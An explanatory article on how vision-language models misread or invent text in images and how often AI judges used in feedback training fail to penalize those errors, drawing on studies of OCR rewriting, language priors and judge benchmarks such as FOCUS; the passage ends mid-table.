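# Misread text in images as an error that AI feedback fails to correct

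## How AI feedback trains models that read images

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to pull totals from receipts, read values off charts and navigate screenshots. These tasks depend on optical character recognition (OCR), which turns text in an image into machine-readable characters. An OCR engine such as Tesseract does only that. A vision-language model recognizes the characters and answers the question in one step, so the user often gets an answer with no transcription to check.

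Models that read images sometimes misread the text in them. Developers try to correct such errors with AI feedback, in which a second model (the judge) scores or ranks the answers of the model being trained (the student). Training then makes the higher-rated answers more likely. This can correct misread text only if the judge rates correct readings above incorrect ones.

A student model asked for the total on a receipt might answer 28.86 when the receipt shows 28.88. *Reasoning-OCR* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) records the same misreading by GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, in an answer to a question about a picture of toy guns with price tags.

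*HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026) presents a small vision-language model for documents and describes a typical way of building one. An image encoder turns the pixels into numerical features. A connector compresses those features into a shorter sequence of tokens, the units a language model works with. The language model then writes the output one token at a time, basing each on the image and the text so far. An 8 and a 6 on the receipt differ by a few pixels of ink, and the language model can use that difference only if the encoder and connector preserve it.

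### Scores, comparisons and references

In the simplest format, the judge gets the image, the question and one answer, and returns a score, often from 1 to 5. In another, it gets two answers and picks the better one. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) extends this comparison to ranking a longer list. If a judge sees only the answer "28.86" to a question about a receipt, it has no other answer to compare it with. If it sees both 28.86 and 28.88, the disputed digit is obvious, but the judge still has to read the receipt to tell which answer is right.

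When a judge compares answers with a reference, it is also given an answer that the developers already trust, and only has to decide whether the student's answer agrees with it. In *VisionThink* (2025), the judge is a language model that compares the two purely as text, which keeps the weaknesses of vision models out of the verdict. The judge prompt in *Vero* (2026) includes the line "Use the reference answer as ground truth for any visual content." A judge can reject 28.86 against a reference of 28.88 without seeing the receipt. But if another model wrote the reference by reading the same receipt, the reference may already contain the misreading.

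The judge can be a general model with a suitable prompt or a reward model, which developers train to score the quality of answers. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, lists both for the same stage of training. The general model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores answers against a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scores answers without one.

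### From verdicts to training

The student receives verdicts in two main forms. One is the preference pair, which consists of two answers to the same question, with the better one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The pairs can come from a judge that compares answers directly or from separate scores for each answer.

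The other form is a reward, a number attached to each answer that the student produces during training. In Park and colleagues' scheme, the student writes several answers to one question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely. Suppose the student answers the receipt question eight times, with 28.88 six times and 28.86 twice. If the judge gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75, and the two misreadings fall below it. If the judge gives all eight answers a 1, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contain no information about the digit.

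*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is an early large example of the preference-pair route. It used GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely used vision-language model, as the judge. Li and colleagues collected about 82,400 instructions, some of them about text-rich images such as documents and logos, and had at least four models from a pool of twelve answer each one. GPT-4V rated every answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems. In each pair of answers, the one with the higher average rating became the preferred answer. Li and colleagues dropped ties, which left 399,400 pairs. Qwen-VL-Chat, a student trained on these pairs, improved by 6.9% on the perception part of the general benchmark MME and by 9.5% on the cognition part.

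Averaging the scores can let small errors in text go uncorrected. If a judge of this kind misses the wrong digit on the receipt and gives both answers 4 for helpfulness, 4 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, the averages tie and the pair is dropped from the data. If the 28.86 answer also has a friendlier explanation and gets a 5 for helpfulness, its average rises to 4.67 against 4.33, and the misreading becomes the chosen answer. These scores are made up, but the rule for combining them is the one in *VLFeedback*. GPT-4V was also one of the twelve models in the pool, so it graded its own answers, and it gave them the highest average by a wide margin.

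Models are used to rate answers mostly because human annotators are slow and expensive. GPT-4V's ratings cost about $0.004 per instruction, including all answers and all aspects rated. Li and colleagues put this at roughly 1/45 of the cost of human annotation, although their table lists $0.50 per sample for an earlier human-labeled dataset, which would make it 1/125. They also found that GPT-4V agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, exactly as often as the humans agreed with one another.

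That 76% concerns overall quality across every kind of instruction, so a judge could reach it while being very poor at checking digits. Li and colleagues trace some of the disagreements to GPT-4V misjudging what the image showed. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes human feedback as high in quality but hard to scale, and automated feedback as scalable but possibly lower in quality.

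Judges can also accept correct answers that an exact-match rule would reject, such as "$28.88" or "The total is 28.88" when the reference is "28.88". *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives this as a reason for using judges in Qwen3-VL, a more recent family of vision-language models. Qwen3-VL's general reinforcement-learning stage covers tasks such as OCR, document parsing and questions about images. In this stage, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3 scores the student's answers against a reference, and fixed rules score whatever a program can verify.

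References largely protect that stage. The risk is probably greater earlier in the pipeline, where reward models derived from Qwen2.5-VL filter the example answers that the student learns to imitate. These models score answers for correctness, completeness and other qualities, and for visual tasks the developers especially emphasize whether an answer interprets the image accurately. Without a trusted transcription, a reward model can only check that by reading the image itself.

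### Measuring a wrong digit

The standard measure of transcription error is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The distance from 28.86 to 28.88 is 1, a single substitution. Character error rate divides the distance by the length of the correct text. 28.88 has five characters, counting the decimal point, so the rate is 1/5, or 20%. Word error rate is the same calculation for whole words. The total is one word and the student has it wrong, so the rate is 100%.

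Neither rate measures how much an error matters. All four outputs below are one edit away from 28.88.

| Output | Edit | Character error rate | Error in the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.86 | one substitution | 20% | 0.02 |
| 98.88 | one substitution | 20% | 70.00 |
| 2888 | one deletion | 20% | 2,859.12 |
| $28.88 | one insertion | 20% | none |

The character error rate also depends on the length of the transcription. If the student transcribes the whole receipt, say 400 characters, and gets only that last digit wrong, the rate drops to 0.25%. That is excellent by the usual standards of OCR, but the total is still wrong.

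One model's training can use both ways of counting. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* uses a reward based on normalized edit distance (edit distance scaled by text length) for plain text in documents. For questions about images, a judge gives 1 if the answer agrees with the reference and 0 otherwise. If the text reward is one minus the error rate, the wrong digit lowers the student's reward for transcribing the receipt by a quarter of a percent. The same digit reduces the reward to 0 when the student answers the question about the total.

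### Misread, invented or badly reasoned

A model can read the text in an image correctly and still answer a question about the image wrongly. The benchmark by He and colleagues has 150 questions that require reasoning over text in images. They sort the failures into text recognition errors, misidentified objects, faulty decisions and misunderstood questions. The toy-gun picture shows why this distinction is useful.

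In one question about a price list, a buyer with $50 wants to buy as many guns as possible for the least money, with 20% off for two or more. In one answer, GPT-4o misread a $28.88 tag as $28.86, added the cheapest gun at $24.97, applied the discount and got $43.06. The same procedure gives the correct total, $43.08, when the tag is read correctly. In another answer, GPT-4o read both prices correctly and calculated $43.08, but then chose a more expensive pair and reported $46.21. An answer can therefore be wrong by more than three dollars even when the character error rate on the price list is zero.

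A judge that only compares final answers with a reference of 43.08 rejects both and cannot tell the student which part to fix. A judge without a reference may accept 43.06, because the calculation behind it is tidy and correct except for one digit near the top.

A misreading is output text that differs from the characters visible in the image. Invented text is a special case, in which the model supplies plausible words or numbers where the image shows none or shows them illegibly. If a coffee stain covers the tax line on the receipt and the student reports a tax of 2.14, it has invented the number. A judge can correct the misread total of 28.86 by examining the image more closely, but it can't recover the tax that way, so the student should report that the line is illegible. The judge has to reward that answer over a confident figure, even though the figure may well look more helpful.

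### How the error gets past the judge

An unpenalized error is a wrong answer that the judge scores or ranks no lower than the correct one. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found that judges often miss errors planted in otherwise good outputs, in some cases more than half of them.

Park and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. In a shared misreading, the judge misperceives the image as the student did. It reads the total on the receipt as 28.86, accepts the student's answer and would mark down a correct 28.88. In the second case, the judge perceives the image correctly but does not apply what it perceives when grading. It answers 28.88 when asked for the total, yet gives the student's 28.86 a high score.

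Park and colleagues investigated the judge's bad verdicts by asking it the underlying visual question directly. They counted a verdict as a failure of perception if the judge also got that question wrong, and as a failure to use what it perceived if it got the question right. They found many failures of both kinds. Their planted errors involved attributes such as color, count and spatial relations, so applying this distinction to printed text is an inference, though a natural one.

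The direct question is also an imperfect test, because "What is the total?" points the judge to one line of the receipt and "How good is this answer?" does not. A judge could answer the first correctly and still never properly read that line while grading. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, treat it as an open dispute whether a judge that fails to react to a change in an image never perceived the change, or perceived it but gave more weight to a language prior, its expectation of which words are likely. They analyze the reading that the verdict uses, regardless of what the judge might report if asked. If that reading is 28.86, or if the judge never checks the answer against the 28.88 it can read, the student's answer keeps its high score.

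## How models misread or invent text

A model can misread a receipt total of 28.88 as 28.86 because its image encoder loses the detail that separates an 8 from a 6, or because its language model writes a more likely string than the one on the receipt. The error looks the same either way, so a single answer rarely reveals the cause. Researchers therefore alter text while keeping it legible, and look at which way the errors go.

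### From the page to the patches

Software usually shrinks large images before a model encodes them, because larger images take more memory and time to process. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models on old books and capped the images at 1,003,520 pixels, about one megapixel. The encoder cuts the resized image into square patches and turns them into visual tokens, each a long list of numbers.

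An image's resolution determines how much text one visual token covers. This example assumes 10-point type, an average character half as wide as the type size, lines 1.2 times the type size apart, and tokens that each cover a patch of 28 × 28 pixels. A point is 1/72 of an inch, so at 93 pixels per inch the type is 10/72 × 93 = 12.9 pixels high. A character is about 6.5 pixels wide, and a line takes up 15.5 pixels. The patch therefore spans 28/6.5 = 4.3 characters and 28/15.5 = 1.8 lines, or nearly eight characters in total. At 200 pixels per inch, it covers fewer than two characters.

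| Pixels per inch | Type height | Characters across a patch | Lines down a patch | Patches per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 12.9 pixels | 4.3 | 1.8 | about 1,030 |
| 104 | 14.4 pixels | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1,280 |
| 200 | 27.8 pixels | 2.0 | 0.8 | about 4,770 |

The middle row shows a Letter page under a one-megapixel cap. The page measures 93.5 square inches, so the cap leaves about 104 pixels per inch, even if the original scan had 200 or 600. Patch sizes also differ between models. With a 32-pixel patch, one token would cover about ten characters at 93 pixels per inch.

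A digit is shorter than the full type height, perhaps 9 pixels at the lowest of these resolutions, so the gap that distinguishes a 6 from an 8 is only a pixel or two wide. A token that contains eight characters may still be legible, because the long list of numbers that represents it can encode several letters. The calculation gives the space available to each character, but only experiments that vary the resolution can show how many errors a lack of space causes.

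### How the language prior fills the gaps

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) write the probability of the next answer token, yᵢ, as p(yᵢ | V, T, y₁…yᵢ₋₁), where V is the visual tokens, T is the prompt tokens, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ is the answer so far. Nothing requires the model to identify the characters before interpreting them.

Bayes' rule gives a simplified account of how this happens. The probability of a text given an image is proportional to p(image | text) × p(text). Suppose a page shows the typo "prbolem". The letter shapes are 50 times as likely if the word is "prbolem" than if it is "problem", but "problem" is 1,000 times as likely in ordinary English. "Problem" is therefore 20 times as probable overall, and the model transcribes it instead of the typo. The numbers are invented, and a neural network does not multiply these two terms separately, but the example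 shows how a prior can outweigh visible evidence.

The language prior often helps, such as when a letter is faint and only one word fits. It helps much less with the last digit of a price. In ordinary language, 28.86 is not much more likely than 28.88, so confusing the two is probably a visual error. The prior is more likely to cause a model to misread 28.98 as 28.99, because prices so often end in .99.

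Liu and colleagues edited photos of two signs, changing MOTEL to MMOTEL and PULL to PULLa. The models they tried still answered with the original words. They then collected 1,730 test samples from public image datasets, choosing isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. Models had to list the visible text or pick the right reading from a few similar options. Humans scored 96.8 on F1, which combines the share of the correct text found with the share of the output that is correct. GPT-4o scored 45.3 and a small Qwen2.5-VL model scored 48.3.

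These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. The samples also include partly hidden and low-contrast text, so the gap between models and humans reflects difficulty making out the text as well as a bias toward familiar words.

To separate the two, Liu and colleagues compared how strongly each layer of the language model favored the wrong token with how much of its attention, the weight it gives to different parts of the input, fell on the text in the image. Layers with more attention on the text favored the wrong token less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. Mixing 10% of the best such layer's output into the last layer raised Qwen2.5-VL's score from 48.3 to 53.8. Retraining on about 10,000 images with deliberately edited text added only 0.8 points, and asking the model to check its answer against the image again added only 0.2.

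### Rewriting legible text

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) ruled out poor image quality as a cause of misreading. They took 1,455 web texts in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and rendered every text as a clean page in 9-point type. One alteration scrambled the inner letters of a word, so that "standard" became "sdanartd". Another replaced letters with lookalikes ("stsndord"), and a third replaced every letter in a word at random ("xkpmewqi"). They did not use scrambling on the Chinese texts because Chinese has no spaces between words.

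The correct answer in this test is the altered text, so a system that returns "standard" has made an error. The prompt asked for all the text on the page and gave no warning about odd spellings. Every letter is legible, unlike in KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of documents with blurred or covered fields.

Lee and colleagues tested eight general vision-language models, five others specialized for OCR, and two traditional engines, Tesseract and docTR. For seven of the 15 systems, the table gives the word error rate on clean English pages and the increase, in percentage points, for each alteration.

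| System | Type | Clean pages | Scrambled | Lookalikes | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 0.31% | +0.17 | +0.72 | +0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialized | 0.16% | +0.61 | +0.84 | +0.10 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialized | 0.25% | +3.42 | +2.48 | +0.76 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | general | 0.34% | +0.13 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | general | 0.40% | +1.94 | +1.98 | +0.59 |
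| Qwen3-VL-4B | general | 0.30% | +3.31 | +3.04 | +1.33 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general | 1.38% | +6.90 | +6.77 | +3.21 |

Error rates rose by at most 0.72 points for the engines, by 0.10 to 3.42 points for the OCR-specialized models, and by up to 6.90 points for the general models. Lee and colleagues attribute this order to the strength of the language prior in each group. But the groups overlap a good deal. Gemini-3-Flash was as stable as the engines, and olmOCR-2-7B, a document specialist, did worse than GPT-5.4-mini.

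They also report the same order in Chinese and Korean, but their figures only partly support this. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate did not rise on altered Chinese, while Tesseract's rose by 0.32 to 0.70 points. Random letters in Korean raised Tesseract's error rate by 3.59 points, more than any other system's.

A higher error rate does not prove that a model restored the original word, so Lee and colleagues sorted the errors on scrambled English words. None of the errors from either engine or from Gemini-3-Flash restored the original, but 24% of those from GPT-5.4-mini did, as did 31% from Qwen3-VL-4B and 59% from olmOCR-2-7B. Most of the remaining errors were within two edits of the altered word.

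These are shares of errors, and there were few errors. Qwen3-VL-4B got 3.95% of the scrambled words wrong, so it rewrote about 1.2% of all the scrambled words.

Qwen3-VL-4B made more errors on the unaltered words than on the scrambled ones. An English page has 599 words on average, and the researchers scrambled about 44 of them. At the reported rates, the model got about 2 of the scrambled words wrong and about 16 of the 555 unaltered ones. On the clean version of the page, it got 2 or 3 words wrong in total. Its error rate on unaltered words was 7.3 times its rate on clean pages, compared with 1.2 to 2.7 times for the engines.

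Accuracy on clean pages did not predict how much scrambling some words would increase errors on the others. Qwen3.5-4B and Gemini-3-Flash both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages, but scrambling multiplied the error rate on unaltered words by 6.3 for Qwen and 1.2 for Gemini. Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and these distant errors share a mechanism. The averages don't show whether the extra errors are spread over all pages or come from a few where a model skipped a passage. If the effect carries over to receipts, a line of odd product abbreviations could cause a model to misread a legible total.

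### When a word returns to its original form

In an earlier version of *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues altered words in 1,706 documents from arXiv and GitHub and tested six vision-language models and Tesseract on them. When the models misread words altered with lookalike letters, they returned the original word 38% to 80% of the time. The share was 18% to 69% for scrambled letters and stayed below 2% for random letters.

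When Tesseract misread a scrambled word, it almost never returned the original, but it did so in about 15% of its failures on words with lookalike letters. An engine can restore a word by accident if it misreads a lookalike as the letter it replaced, and some of the models' restorations are presumably accidents too. Scrambled words allow a cleaner comparison because misreading one letter can't put the others back in order. On scrambled words from arXiv, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL restored the original in 69% of its failures, compared with 54% for the 4-billion-parameter version, which is a weaker language model.

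In the 2026 version, Lee and colleagues highlighted a single word on each of 500 pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words, 6.0% of the words with lookalikes and none of the random ones. It rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal representation of each altered word with that of the original. Of the 20 scrambled words the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter whose representation had changed least.

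The model gave more attention to a scrambled word than to the same word spelled correctly, at least in some early and late layers. So the scrambling affected its processing even when its answer used the standard spelling. Park and colleagues found a similar mismatch in judges that perceive an image correctly but grade as if they hadn't. However, the evidence on rewriting comes from one small model, and attention shows where a model draws information from but not how it uses that information.

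In about 4% of cases, the model returned a word that was neither the altered one nor the original. Most of these words came from elsewhere on the page. In an article on disruptive innovation, it read an altered "Leonardo" as "innovation", and in a listing for a keto diet audiobook, it read "health" as "keto". A judge that checks whether an answer suits the document would accept both.

### Product codes, prompts and larger models

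These alterations covered only words made entirely of letters, so they do not measure errors in prices. A smaller test by Lee and colleagues comes closer, using ten-character product codes such as B0CNSR37BD, which contain no word that a model could restore from prior expectations. Models had to find these codes in 150 real compliance documents. Those that read the page images directly had a median F1 of 68.6%. The median was 93.5% for pipelines in which one system transcribed the page and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, picked out the codes.

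This comparison measures more than reading, because the pipelines used a much stronger language model to find the codes, and several used OCR-specialized vision-language models to transcribe them. The best direct reader, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.8%, above the Tesseract pipeline's 86.4%. Qwen3-VL-4B scored only 35.3%, far lower than expected from its results on altered text.

An explicit instruction helps somewhat. When Lee and colleagues warned Qwen3-VL-4B about typos and told it not to correct anything, scrambling raised its error rate by 1.07 points instead of 2.04, but its error rate on clean pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. Larger models read clean text better, but they were not reliably more faithful to altered text. On average, the three alterations raised the error rate by 0.94 points for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and by 1.38 points for the 30-billion-parameter version.

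### Ancient Greek and Arabic

Tests on English web text may exaggerate the problem, because models have seen so much of it. Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a similar test on Ancient Greek and Arabic. They compared two general models from the Qwen3-VL family and three OCR-specialized models with Tesseract and with Kraken, an OCR engine that its developers had trained on similar books. In the strongest alteration, they shuffled all the letters within a sentence, keeping only the word lengths, and rendered the result as a page that each system had to reproduce.

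The median character error rate of the vision-language models rose by 12.6 to 42.5 percentage points in Greek and by 10.6 to 26.2 in Arabic. The engines' rate rose by 2.8 to 6.1 points in Greek and by 2.5 to 5.7 in Arabic. Shuffling whole words changed the rate by at most 0.6 points in Greek and 1.7 in Arabic. The models seem to rely on familiar words much more than on familiar sentences. Karamolegkou and colleagues add that the models may be bad at reading unfamiliar letter sequences, which would raise the error rate even if the models weren't changing them into real words.

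On unaltered Arabic scans, 44.5% of the vision-language models' misreadings were real Arabic words, compared with 21.9% for Kraken and 34.3% for Tesseract. The gaps were smaller in Greek, where the figures were 27.2%, 17.1% and 21.2%. A spell checker would miss these real-word errors, and a judge that doesn't reread the page probably would too.

A wrong but real word looks like evidence that the model ignored the image. To test this, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated the "image gain" of each output token:

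gain = log p(token | image, prompt) − log p(token | prompt)

Both terms include the earlier output as context. A gain near zero means that the token was about as likely without the image. In Greek, olmOCR-2-7B's whole-word substitutions had a lower gain than its small visual confusions, as expected if the prior produced them. Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong words, by contrast, depended on the image more than its accent errors did, so the image can also push a model toward the wrong word.

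The language prior is one cause of misreadings, and how much it contributes depends on the model and the script. Karamolegkou and colleagues tried to weaken it with M3ID, a decoding method that subtracts part of the prediction the model makes without the image from its normal prediction. M3ID reduced the two Qwen models' median error rates by 1.1 and 1.7 points in Greek but increased them by 7.8 and 2.9 points in Arabic.

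### Where general models beat OCR engines

Reading altered text is an unusual task that favors systems that rely less on which words are likely, but general models often do better than engines on ordinary text. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 systems on 175 documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most are typewritten reports that survive as noisy black-and-white scans of microfilm. The table gives each type of system's best result on unaltered text in three of the studies, as a word error rate (WER) or character error rate (CER).

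| Text | General model | OCR-specialized model | OCR engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English, WER (Lee and colleagues) | 0.22% | 0.14% | 0.31% |
| Clean Chinese, CER (Lee and colleagues) | 0.77% | 1.94% | 5.53% |
| Clean Korean, WER (Lee and colleagues) | 4.85% | 4.03% | 40.10% |
| Greek scans, median CER (Karamolegkou and colleagues) | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Arabic scans, median CER (Karamolegkou and colleagues) | 11.3% | 10.5% | 3.1% |
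| Uruguayan documents, median CER (Gardella and colleagues) | 1.72% | 4.00% | 5.74% |

The engine behind the Greek and Arabic figures is Kraken, which had specialized training. On the same scans, Tesseract had median error rates of 7.5% in Greek and 24.6% in Arabic, and all five vision-language models beat it in Arabic. An engine that suits the documents is more accurate, but a general model will often make fewer errors on a mix of receipts, forms and screenshots.

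The medians also don't show how bad the worst pages are. On the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. The engine docTR had a higher median, 5.74%, but a lower mean, 10.23%. Vision-language models occasionally skip large parts of a page or repeat the same few tokens until they reach their output limit. Karamolegkou and colleagues found such repetition only in vision-language models. On 49 Arabic lines, repetition by LightOnOCR-1B raised its average character error rate to 6,894%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted characters count as errors.

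### Wrong names at a low error rate

Runaway repetition is easy to detect, but Gardella and colleagues worry more about errors that barely affect the score. They found that some models replaced the names of people and countries with different ones, mostly where the original was clearly legible. In lists of names, some models added people who were not on the page. The archive serves as evidence in human rights investigations, so a false name matters far more than a missing accent.

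At a character error rate of 1.72%, a page of 2,000 characters needs about 34 edits to correct. The errors could all be harmless missing accents, or they could include María changed to Marta and 1974 changed to 1976. Gardella and colleagues expect names and dates to be especially prone to error because they are hard to infer from the surrounding text. Their qualitative analysis shows that general models make these substitutions, but it doesn't measure how often.

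The models also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 was instructed to preserve the original spelling, but it corrected the typist's "avejas" to *abejas* (bees) while leaving "permamentes" unchanged. One preserved typo therefore doesn't show that the rest of a transcription is literal.

### Text that the image does not show

When an image is damaged, a model fills in more of the text from its prior expectations. A model that reads clean images well may still misread blurred or noisy ones, and this kind of damage disrupts the reading of charts and tables more than that of ordinary documents. If a model misreads a chart label, it can attach a correctly read number to the wrong bar and give a wrong answer.

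Gardella and colleagues told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. Most of the models whose output they compared still wrote plausible words for a region with no recoverable text.

Different models wrote different words for the same region, which Gardella and colleagues take as a sign that the words came from language priors and not from the image. That variety could be useful for AI feedback, because a judge model that invents text for a stained tax line will probably disagree with what the student model invented, unless the same misreadings recur across models.

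## How often judges let wrong text pass

When a student misreads a receipt, the judge may misread it the same way, or it may read the receipt differently and accept the answer anyway. A short formula separates the two cases. Among the student's misreadings, let s be the share that the judge also makes, so that both models read the same wrong text. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts the student's answer in those cases, and b the probability that it accepts the answer in the others. A misreading that the judge accepts is an unpenalized error, so:

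unpenalized share = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of the misreadings it shares with the student and 15% of those it doesn't. If it shares 40% of the student's misreadings (s = 0.40), it accepts 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.47, or 47% of them. If it shares only 5% (s = 0.05), it accepts 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.19, or 19%. In this invented example, the judge lets through about two and a half times as many errors at the higher value of s, with the same acceptance rates for shared and unshared misreadings.

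In some of the misreadings that the judge doesn't share, it misreads the same text in another way. If an image shows 28.88, and the student reads 28.86 while the judge reads 28.80, the judge might give 28.86 and 28.88 the same low score. The judge then objects to the student's answer without penalizing it relative to the correct one.

### Planted errors and the student's own errors

Researchers often test judges with planted errors because they then know what is wrong with each answer. A researcher might change a receipt total from the correct 28.88 to 28.38 and check whether the judge still prefers the original. Because the planted digit doesn't depend on how the receipt looks, the judge is unlikely to misread the total as exactly 28.38. So s is close to zero, and the test measures almost only b.

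The things that make a student misread text, such as small type or a familiar word, can also mislead the judge. If the judge in the example shares 40% of the student's own misreadings, it lets 47% of them pass, but a test with planted errors would give a figure between 15% and 19%.

Planted errors can also make a judge look worse than it is, because researchers often choose errors that are hard to notice, which raises b. If a student misreads the total on a coffee shop receipt as 98.88, the item prices show that the total is wrong, so a judge may catch this mistake more easily than a subtle planted one. The miss rate on planted errors is therefore a lower limit on the miss rate for the student's own errors only if the student's errors are at least as hard to spot.

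### Benchmarks of general judging

The first benchmarks for judges of this kind measured how often they agreed with a trusted verdict on which of two answers was better. Wu lists the three groups of tasks in VL-RewardBench (2024) as general instructions, hallucination detection and reasoning. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) presents a reward model with seven billion parameters whose average accuracy across the groups, 70.0%, was the highest at the time. Picking at random would give about 50%.

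*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer chosen by experts. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed with the experts on 72% of them. Newer models have replaced both, so these results are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's six domains include correctness, safety and questions about images, but none is devoted to reading text.

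*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) includes a set of image-editing comparisons labeled "text", on which judges agreed with the human verdict 54% to 83% of the time. Judges in this set compare two edited pictures, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether they would notice a wrong total in a written answer.

### Miss rates in FOCUS

FOCUS, a 2026 benchmark by Khan and colleagues, comes closer because every wrong answer has a known error. They selected 600 images with questions from seven existing benchmarks, including one on documents. Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model, answered each question, and the researchers checked the answers. The model then rewrote the answers to introduce one specified type of error at a time.

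Human annotators compared each altered answer with the original. They kept errors that were subtle but should lower the score, and rejected those that were obvious or made no sense. They put harmless changes, such as paraphrases, in a separate group. This left 1,253 answers with errors and 473 with harmless changes. A second part of FOCUS tests judges of generated images.

The judges were Gemini-3.1-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. The table shows the share of errors in written answers that each judge missed with a plain prompt. The last column shows how often each judge's single score stayed the same after a harmless change.

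| Judge | Errors missed, single score | Errors missed, comparison | Errors missed, with reference | Score unchanged after harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 32.3% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% | 18.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 50.0% |

A miss means something slightly different in each format. When the judge scored answers one at a time, it missed an error if it gave the altered answer the same score as the original. In a comparison, it missed the error unless it picked the original as the only winner, so ties counted as misses. Khan and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite order. When the judge had a reference, it missed the error if it gave the altered answer a perfect score.

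Ties and reversed verdicts have different effects in training. A pipeline like the one in *VLFeedback* drops tied pairs, but a reversed verdict labels the wrong answer as the preferred one. The miss rates for comparisons count both, so they don't show how often a judge would have rewarded the error.

The results with a reference are surprisingly poor, given that the reference was the original answer and differed from the altered one only in the planted error. A judge could have found the error by comparing the two texts, without looking at the image. When Khan and colleagues used a newly generated reference with different wording, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15.1% to 18.8% and Qwen's from 21.8% to 23.1%. A difference from the reference is harder to overlook when the answer is short, such as a receipt total, so these rates probably overstate the risk for short answers.

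Gemini also had an advantage as a judge. The original answers were its own, and the researchers had checked them, so the benchmark favors images that Gemini can read correctly. Gemini may do worse on images it misreads.

### Scores that change for the wrong reasons

The single-score results are probably worse than the miss rates suggest. Claude's score stayed the same after 41.6% of real errors and 43.1% of harmless changes, so it changed almost as often when nothing was wrong. The gap was 3.7 points for GPT-5.4, 11.1 for Gemini and 9.4 for Qwen. A changed score is therefore weak evidence that the judge noticed the error. A judge that had noticed the errors would mostly lower its scores, but the published rates don't show whether scores rose or fell.

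Khan and colleagues' most successful change to the single-score prompt was to ask for separate scores on qualities such as trustworthiness and visual grounding, which lowered miss rates to between 24.6% and 33.3%. They counted an error as missed only if every relevant score stayed the same, which gives the judge more chances to register a change. GPT-5.4's miss rate fell from 44.1% to 28.2%, but the share of harmless edits that left its scores unchanged also fell, from 47.8% to 28.4%, so it didn't get better at telling errors from harmless edits.

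A general scoring rubric on its own didn't help either. All four judges missed more errors with it, some slightly and others considerably, and Claude's miss rate rose to 47.6%.

The comparisons are more convincing. The judges picked the original over an answer with a real error in 77% to 87% of cases, far more often than chance. But when the two answers differed only in harmless ways, the judges treated them as equal in fewer than one in five cases. If they also tended to prefer the original in those pairs, part of their success at finding errors comes from preferring its wording.

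### What sharing a misreading does to these rates

If the miss rates in FOCUS stand in for b, the formula can estimate how often a judge might accept a student's own misreadings. GPT-5.4 missed 44.1% of planted errors with single scores and 15.7% in comparisons, a difference of about 28 points. Suppose it shared 40% of a student's misreadings, accepted 95% of those in either format, and missed the rest at its FOCUS rates. It would then accept 64.5% of all the student's misreadings with single scores and 47.4% in comparisons, a difference of only 17 points.

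Comparisons help more with errors the judge can see than with errors that look right to it. They might also reduce s, because seeing 28.86 next to 28.88 could prompt the judge to recheck the last digit. FOCUS can't test this, since its planted errors don't come from misreading the image. A comparison also needs a correct answer in the pair, which it won't have if the student misreads the total every time.

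### Numbers, charts and signs

Three types of planted error in FOCUS can involve text in the image. Numerical errors change values such as counts, percentages and dates. A second type misrepresents structured content such as charts, tables, labels and text overlays. A third contradicts visible facts, such as the word STOP on a sign.

| Type of error | Number planted | Example |
|---|---|---|
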